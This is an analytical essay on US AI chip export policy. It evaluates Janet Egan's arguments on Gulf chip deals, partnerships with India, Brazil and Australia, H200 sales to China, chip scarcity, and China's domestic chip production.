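Microsoft's experience suggests a company will meet demanding conditions to get chips. Microsoft, which is investing $15.2 billion in the Emirates, says it won licences under Biden largely because of its work on the government's security requirements. For a time, Washington also used access to chips as leverage over G42. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that in November 2025 the Commerce Department approved 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors for G42 and the Saudi company Humain, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements".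 By July 2026 only a first batch had reached G42.

The administration gave up this leverage on 14 July 2026, when the Commerce Department moved the Emirates into the same export category as long-standing NATO allies. G42 could then buy as many chips as it could afford without the earlier security conditions. The limits on Chinese remote access also lapsed, because officials had written them into the licences. Just Security found no new security commitments in return, only a reported promise that G42 would become a mostly American-owned company. Egan was right that the Emiratis needed American chips, but her plan also required Washington to keep asking for something in exchange, which it stopped doing after 14 months.

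The November 2026 rule restored part of one safeguard by covering data centres in the Emirates that serve Chinese companies above the threshold. It does not limit the size of G42's own clusters.

### What other countries would get

Egan proposes making American AI attractive enough that countries unlikely to overtake the United States do not look elsewhere. She prioritizes India and Brazil because both have large AI ambitions and could move closer to China. She sees India as the easier partner because it has banned more than 200 Chinese apps and kept Huawei out of its 5G networks, although it has also let smugglers send AI chips to Russia. She suggests an agreement with Delhi that includes work on public services and drug development.

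Brazil let Huawei into its 5G networks and is planning a 4.75-gigawatt data centre complex that would rent space to foreign cloud companies, some of which Egan thinks would probably be Chinese. She would therefore attach limits on Chinese remote access to any large chip sale, and offer cooperation in areas such as agriculture in return. So far Washington has imposed a restriction without offering that cooperation. The November 2026 rule added Brazil, along with Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, to the countries where exports of advanced chips need a licence, because of the risk of diversion. BIS exempted sales to qualifying American companies there, so the burden falls mostly on Brazilian buyers.

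If power shortages force American companies to build frontier clusters abroad, Egan would put them in Australia, with Britain as a partner. The three countries already share nuclear submarine technology under the AUKUS agreement. Australia has land, sun and a precedent in Pine Gap, the secret outback base it runs jointly with the United States under a 1966 treaty. Britain would contribute researchers and its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, but it has expensive electricity and slow planning. Egan, a former Australian official, stresses that remote Australian sites would be safe from most physical threats. That advantage looks larger now than in 2025, because Iranian drones and missiles have struck data centres in Bahrain and the Emirates. Just Security reported that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March 2026.

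Egan would use public money to help American companies win business abroad. The Development Finance Corporation, which invests in poorer countries to further US foreign policy, had used nearly $50 billion of its $60 billion limit and could not operate in high-income countries. She asked Congress to raise its funding, loosen that restriction and make AI a priority. The Export-Import Bank, with $135 billion in financing authority, could lend to foreign buyers of American systems. She also wants the government to pay for useful AI applications, such as medical ones, and give researchers in partner countries credits to use American compute. She thinks AI companies neglect such applications because a product built around one model may be obsolete when the next arrives.

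The administration adopted much of this approach in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which made it a national goal to export American chips, models and applications together. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), Egan commented that the plan would need "sustained diplomatic and commercial engagement" to restore America's reputation as a reliable partner. She later co-wrote *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad*, a comment on the resulting American AI Exports Program, with Geoffrey Gertz, Daniel Remler and Ruby Scanlon.

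Her answer to worries about sovereignty is mainly technical. Confidential computing keeps a customer's data encrypted in memory while the chip processes it, so that even the cloud provider cannot read it. In federated learning, developers train a shared model on data that stays with its owners, and homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted data. These methods could reassure a government that fears American surveillance, but not one that fears losing its supply to an export ban, which is the fear the Framework did most to encourage. Her example of Norwegian salmon applies to any supplier or customer powerful enough to do harm.

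### Separate deals or a revised system of tiers

The most serious objection to this kind of strategy came from the Carnegie Endowment, which argued in May 2025 that negotiating with countries one by one would overwhelm the government and that a revised version of the tiers would work better. The objection is awkward for Egan because she and Michaels had told BIS to match its rules to its capacity to enforce them. In her July report, Egan describes the agency as overwhelmed, then asks it to work out detailed agreements with the State Department's help.

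Egan accepts that tailored agreements take "substantial diplomatic resources" and so limits her list to six countries. Two of those, Australia and Britain, were in the Framework's top tier and needed no relief from caps. Small orders would still go through easily, as she and Michaels had asked in April. But many other countries, such as Malaysia and Poland, would have no deal, and their companies may want more than a small order. She needs a general rule for these countries, and a tier with published security conditions is an obvious candidate. CNAS's *Promote and Protect America's AI Advantage* (2025) had recommended something similar in January, using the Framework's scheme for validated companies to make large exports conditional on meeting security standards.

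Events in the Emirates partly support Carnegie. The first large approval took six months and covered a small fraction of the reported annual quota. Just Security attributes the delay to disputes within the administration and to pressure on the Emiratis to deliver promised investments, so a shortage of staff was not the only cause. Published conditions would have made it harder to mix security with investment pledges. But the administration eventually abandoned its safeguards by moving the Emirates into a more favoured group of countries, and it could have done the same under a revised tier system.

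Egan's proposals would be easier to enforce if BIS published one set of security conditions for all large buyers and negotiated individually only with the few countries able to build at frontier scale. Her July report is compatible with this, since it urges the administration to "clarify and set security standards" in whatever replaced the Framework. By December 2026 BIS had set a worldwide rule on Chinese cloud customers but had not replaced the Framework's security standards for foreign data centres.

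## Whether American chips should be sold to China

Egan wanted the United States to deny China both frontier and subfrontier compute. The Trump administration began moving the other way in the summer of 2025, starting with the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the October 2023 limits. The chip earned Nvidia between $12 billion and $15 billion in 2024, according to the Brookings commentary *Ball game's over* (2026). The Commerce Department blocked the H20 in April 2025 and reversed itself in July. In August it let Nvidia sell the H20 and AMD sell the MI308 on condition that the government received 15 percent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service wrote in *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) that this payment might violate the Constitution's ban on export taxes and a federal statute that forbids BIS to charge for licences.

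There was little to collect from H20 sales because Chinese officials, citing security concerns, told companies not to buy the chip. VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call puts H20 sales for that quarter at about $50 million.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much stronger chip one generation behind its Blackwell line. BIS issued the rule on 13 January 2026. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that officials had previously presumed they would refuse these licences, but would now judge each application on its merits. The next day Trump put a 25 percent tariff on imports of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the rule requires each chip to go through a testing laboratory in the United States before it goes to China, so the government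 can take its share when the chip enters the country. This may get around the ban on export taxes.

In CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), Egan and research associate James Sanders estimated how many chips China could buy under the policy. BIS had capped shipments of each model at half the number sold for use in the United States. They estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85 percent of them to American customers, so the cap would allow China 850,000. AMD's chip brought the total to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s, nearly as much computing power as OpenAI had worldwide in late 2025. They put China's own production for 2026 at 390,000, the average of two widely differing forecasts.

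Washington approved chip sales to about ten Chinese companies, but few chips shipped at first. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that shipments so far were "trivial". Beijing approved deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.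 Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter includes no such sales.

### Whether sales make China dependent

Supporters of the sales wanted to keep Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a software platform that the company has refined for nearly two decades and stocked with libraries of ready-made code. A laboratory that has written its programs for CUDA and trained its engineers on it has a good reason to buy Nvidia again. In the best version of the argument, the sales are worthwhile even if China's dependence is temporary, because for some years Chinese money goes to Nvidia instead of Huawei and Chinese engineers improve software for American chips. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, said in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts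 H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

In *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (Just Security, September 2025), Egan granted much of this but denied that the dependence would last. She compared a chip to a generator. A power company can raise its prices or cut a customer off, but a generator's maker can't control how the owner uses it once it is running. The owner can later replace it with another brand or run the two side by side. A Chinese company that owns Nvidia chips can likewise run domestic software on them and add Chinese chips as those improve.

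The comparison describes control well but makes switching chips look too easy. A lamp runs on any generator, but engineers have to rewrite and tune CUDA code before it runs well on another chip. Egan calls this a "significant, but surmountable" challenge and offers as proof two American companies that moved away from Nvidia without any government telling them to. Anthropic first trained its Claude models on Nvidia chips and has since moved most of its computing to other hardware, mainly Amazon's Trainium chips, with some Google processors. Google DeepMind also relied on Nvidia for its early breakthroughs and now trains its Gemini models on Google's own chips.

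Egan argues that Beijing gives Chinese companies much stronger reasons to do the same. It has issued energy-efficiency rules that discourage the use of some American chips, and has warned publicly about their security. Chinese buyers have also learned from the export controls that Washington may cut them off. When she wrote, DeepSeek was training on American chips while adapting its models to run on Chinese ones, and Huawei was investing in ways to make CUDA work with other companies' hardware.

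Her American examples show that good engineers can move frontier training to different chips, but not that Chinese engineers will have enough good chips to move it to. Google's processors come from TSMC, which Huawei could use only through a front company. The evidence since then points to a partial switch. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend chip. But by the end of October 2026, an eight-chip Nvidia H200 server in mainland China cost more than 6 million yuan, about three times its price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Chinese officials had reportedly offered companies a limited number of H200s for training and wanted them to use Chinese processors for running models. Chinese companies seem to depend on Nvidia most for training.

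Egan says little about the other argument for selling, that Chinese revenue pays for American research, and Nvidia's accounts are a better answer to it than anything in her article. 黃 (2026), in *黃仁勳一走風向就變了！代理執行長證實：輝達H200停止銷往中國* on the Taiwanese site Newtalk, put the licensed sales at about 2.1 percent of the company's $115.8 billion quarterly revenue. In the previous quarter, Nvidia reported operating income of $64 billion after operating expenses of $8.2 billion, which include all its research. Nvidia therefore does not need Chinese customers to pay its engineers. Jensen Huang once estimated the Chinese market at $50 billion a year, but only if Nvidia could sell more competitive chips there. Even that would be about 12 percent of the revenue Nvidia expects this fiscal year, and while its chips are in short supply, much of it would replace sales to other customers.

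### Rented compute and the July 2025 argument

Egan concludes that if Washington wants lasting leverage, American companies should rent out computing power or export models and applications, which would earn money without giving up influence. This is hard to reconcile with her view that remote access was a bigger worry than smuggling. She writes in the same article that what ultimately matters is "how much computing power China can marshal", and rented chips add to that total during the lease. The two positions are compatible if Chinese customers rent below frontier scale from a provider that checks who they are, which is roughly what she and Heim proposed in 2023. But a government that distrusts American chips because Washington might stop selling them has even more reason to distrust a service that Washington can switch off. Chinese companies have been less cautious than their government,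 as ByteDance's leases in Malaysia show.

Egan's position may also be inconsistent with her July 2025 report, which argued that the country that leads in deploying compute worldwide will have leverage over the rules and norms for its use. The strategy in that report relied on other countries finding it hard to switch suppliers. If a chip is only a generator, it is not obvious why buying American chips would tie Brazil or India to America any more than it would tie China.

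The answer depends partly on who runs the hardware and what alternatives the buyer has. When Microsoft builds a data centre abroad, it keeps the chips, sets the price and can refuse a customer, so it is a utility in Egan's sense. China has Huawei and heavy state funding for its chip industry, while Brazil has no domestic maker of advanced AI chips. Both of Egan's claims can be true where an American company runs the data centre and the host country has no chip industry of its own.

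They are harder to reconcile in the Emirates. G42 owns its chips and can now buy more without security conditions, so Washington's remaining leverage is that G42 will want the next generation. That leverage still matters because AI chips go out of date quickly, which suggests that the generator comparison understates the advantage of being the only good supplier. Egan and Sanders also warned in January 2026 that third countries could end up "locked-in on the Chinese tech stack". By Egan's own reasoning, Huawei's chips alone would not do that, because Chinese companies would also have to run the data centres or supply the software and models.

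### Every chip has another buyer

Egan's second argument is about the shortage of chips, and does not depend on what China does with them. In *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (CNAS, May 2026), Sanders, Egan and Rory Madigan argued that chips had replaced electricity as the main limit on AI companies. TSMC's chief executive had said that demand for its most advanced processes was about three times what it could produce, and a new factory takes two to four years to build. Memory was short too, partly because HBM uses three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Renting an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more than it had several years earlier, although computing normally gets cheaper as better hardware arrives.

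The H200 is an older design, but making it requires TSMC's wafers and advanced packaging, as well as HBM, just as newer chips do. The three analysts therefore treat each chip that goes to China as one fewer for American and allied companies. CSIS's *Export Controls* reports that other analysts also fear H200s for China would displace comparable or better chips for American customers.

Their best evidence is from March 2026, when Nvidia moved capacity at TSMC from the H200 to Vera Rubin, its next generation, after regulatory uncertainty had stalled the Chinese sales. OpenAI, Google and other American companies had placed firm orders for Vera Rubin. The episode shows that the trade-off is real, at least for one company at one moment, but not that the exchange is one for one. TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell on its four-nanometre process and Vera Rubin on its three-nanometre process, so the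 H200 competes less directly for wafers with Vera Rubin than with Blackwell.

BIS anticipated this problem in its January rule, which requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert manufacturing capacity from them. Egan and Sanders doubted that any exporter could honestly certify this. SK Hynix, which has about 60 percent of the HBM market, had sold its entire output for 2026, and Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of its core customers' demand. An exporter might be able to do so for chips already in a warehouse, but not for new production. The rule also protects only American buyers, so Nvidia could divert chips from British or Japanese customers to China without breaching it.

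Egan and Sanders had similar doubts about the exporter's promise that no military user would get access. The rule relies on Chinese companies such as Alibaba to screen their own cloud customers, although Chinese law obliges these companies to help the military and security services. Egan and Sanders also cited CSET research on organisations that had won several AI contracts from the Chinese military. Nearly three-quarters of these organisations were civilian firms that reported no state ownership.

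If chips are so scarce, selling them to Germany or India should deprive American companies of as many as selling them to China would. The May report answers that most exports go to data centres that American firms build abroad, and that those firms can use the chips to serve customers or do research. Without foreign sites, a shortage of buildings with power might hold those firms back again. This is a good answer for a Microsoft data centre in Britain, but it does not cover chips that a foreign company or government buys for itself. For those, the authors argue instead that democracies are less likely than China to use AI against American interests.

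The shortage is also temporary. TSMC's chief executive expected supply to meet demand in 2027, while the head of SK Hynix thought the memory shortage could last until 2030. Once buyers can get as many chips as they want, a sale to China no longer takes a chip from an American laboratory, and the extra revenue becomes a real gain. Egan would then have to rely on her older argument that China should not have the computing power at all. That argument is weaker if exports stay small. She and Sanders accept that the American lead will grow if American compute keeps tripling each year while sales to China stay fixed, though they think the sales would still do some harm.

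### China's own production

Selling or withholding Nvidia's chips matters less if China can make enough of its own. Egan wrote about this problem in December 2025 with Michelle Nie, a visiting fellow at CNAS, and Autumn Dorsey of the Heritage Foundation, in CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production*. Reuters had just reported that China had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, the kind that prints the finest circuits. The three considered the prototype a distant threat because it would not be commercially useful before 2030, and they worried more about older deep ultraviolet machines that China can still buy.

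Chinese chipmakers use these machines to make finer circuits by multipatterning, or printing one layer of a chip in several passes. The method is slow and expensive and spoils more chips, but it can produce processors good enough for AI. American rules banned sales to the whole country only for the best deep ultraviolet machines. Chinese companies could freely buy the others unless the rules barred them by name. In 2024 Chinese customers bought 70 percent of the immersion deep ultraviolet machines that ASML sold. Chinese firms spent $38 billion that year with the five leading American and allied equipment makers, 66 percent more than in 2022.

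Nie, Dorsey and Egan want Washington and its allies to close this gap and to stop servicing the machines already in China. They cite one expert who says that ASML must service its tools about every six months, and they expect China's machines to deteriorate significantly within a year without that servicing. If they are right, a servicing ban would cut production much sooner than a sales ban, but little evidence supports the estimate. They prefer an agreement with the Netherlands and Japan, but note that BIS could act alone by extending its authority over foreign-made equipment. They admit that ASML, Tokyo Electron and Nikon would lose sales while American companies benefited, and that China would retaliate.

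Memory may limit China's chip production more than lithography does. One of the two forecasts behind the estimate of 390,000 chips assumes that Huawei will use all the HBM it can get, and Egan and Sanders say output could be much higher if China solved its HBM shortage. The ban of December 2024 covers only sales to China, so front companies elsewhere might still buy HBM on its behalf. The May 2026 report therefore proposes that manufacturers sell HBM only to approved chip designers, wherever the buyer is. This is practical because so few companies need HBM that is not already part of a chip. It would not restrict HBM that China makes itself. The Congressional Research Service noted in September 2025 that Changxin Memory Technologies, which leads that effort, was not on the Entity List and could still buy American chipmaking equipment.

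### Whether the controls have backfired

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with corporate supporters, believes that such measures make China stronger. Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, recalls that five years earlier Nvidia dominated the Chinese market and Chinese developers wrote their software for CUDA. After the controls, Chinese firms concluded that they could not rely on a supplier Washington might cut off. Huawei won their business, spent more on research and improved its chips. Castro accepts that the controls delayed Chinese projects, but he thinks they have also made China a more capable competitor to America.

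Nie, Dorsey and Egan reply that "that ship has sailed", because Beijing has pursued self-sufficiency for over a decade and new restrictions will not change its mind. The timing supports them, since China adopted its national plan to lead the world in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030 in 2014, well before the American controls. But Castro's argument is mostly about Chinese companies, which were happy to buy from Nvidia despite the plan, and Egan wrote that the controls had damaged trust in American suppliers. Both arguments can be right, since Beijing wanted a domestic industry anyway and the controls made Chinese companies willing to buy from it.

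Castro has more trouble defending the remedy, because he acknowledges that Chinese agencies often oppose a return to American suppliers even when Washington relaxes its rules. A Brookings commentary a week later focused on this opposition. It reported that by mid-May 2026 no Chinese company had bought an H200, because Beijing would not allow it. Brookings suggests that Chinese officials accept weaker AI models for now to build a chip industry, much as they kept Visa and Mastercard out while a domestic payment network matured. It adds that these officials learned from the H20 affair not to rely on American permission. It argues that Chinese companies can manage without American chips, and that Beijing cares more about spreading useful AI through the economy than about having the best model.

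Brookings concluded that American firms had "exactly zero market share" in China's AI chip market and no prospect of regaining their dominance. The market share figure is out of date. Besides the $2.4 billion in H200 sales, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had by October ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards, with a total list price of over $35 billion. The price of smuggled and resold servers also makes it hard to believe that Chinese companies no longer need American hardware. But in November Beijing was still withholding approval for large imports of the H200, so Brookings was right about Chinese policy.

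Beijing's refusal badly weakens the case for selling, because China cannot become dependent on chips that its government keeps out. It bears out Egan's prediction that Beijing would guard against lock-in, but counts against her claim that access to American chips would "not meaningfully diminish" China's efforts to make its own. Paul Triolo, an analyst quoted by Brookings, thinks large H200 purchases could slow the adoption of Chinese chips and bring back dependence on an American platform. If Chinese officials share that view, the supporters of sales correctly predicted the effect of the chips but wrongly expected Beijing to allow it.

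The refusal also meant that China received far fewer chips than the 890,000 Egan and Sanders had feared. But in early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, unused, three times the number of processors in xAI's Grok 4 cluster. TSMC and the memory makers had produced them with scarce capacity that could otherwise have supplied American buyers.
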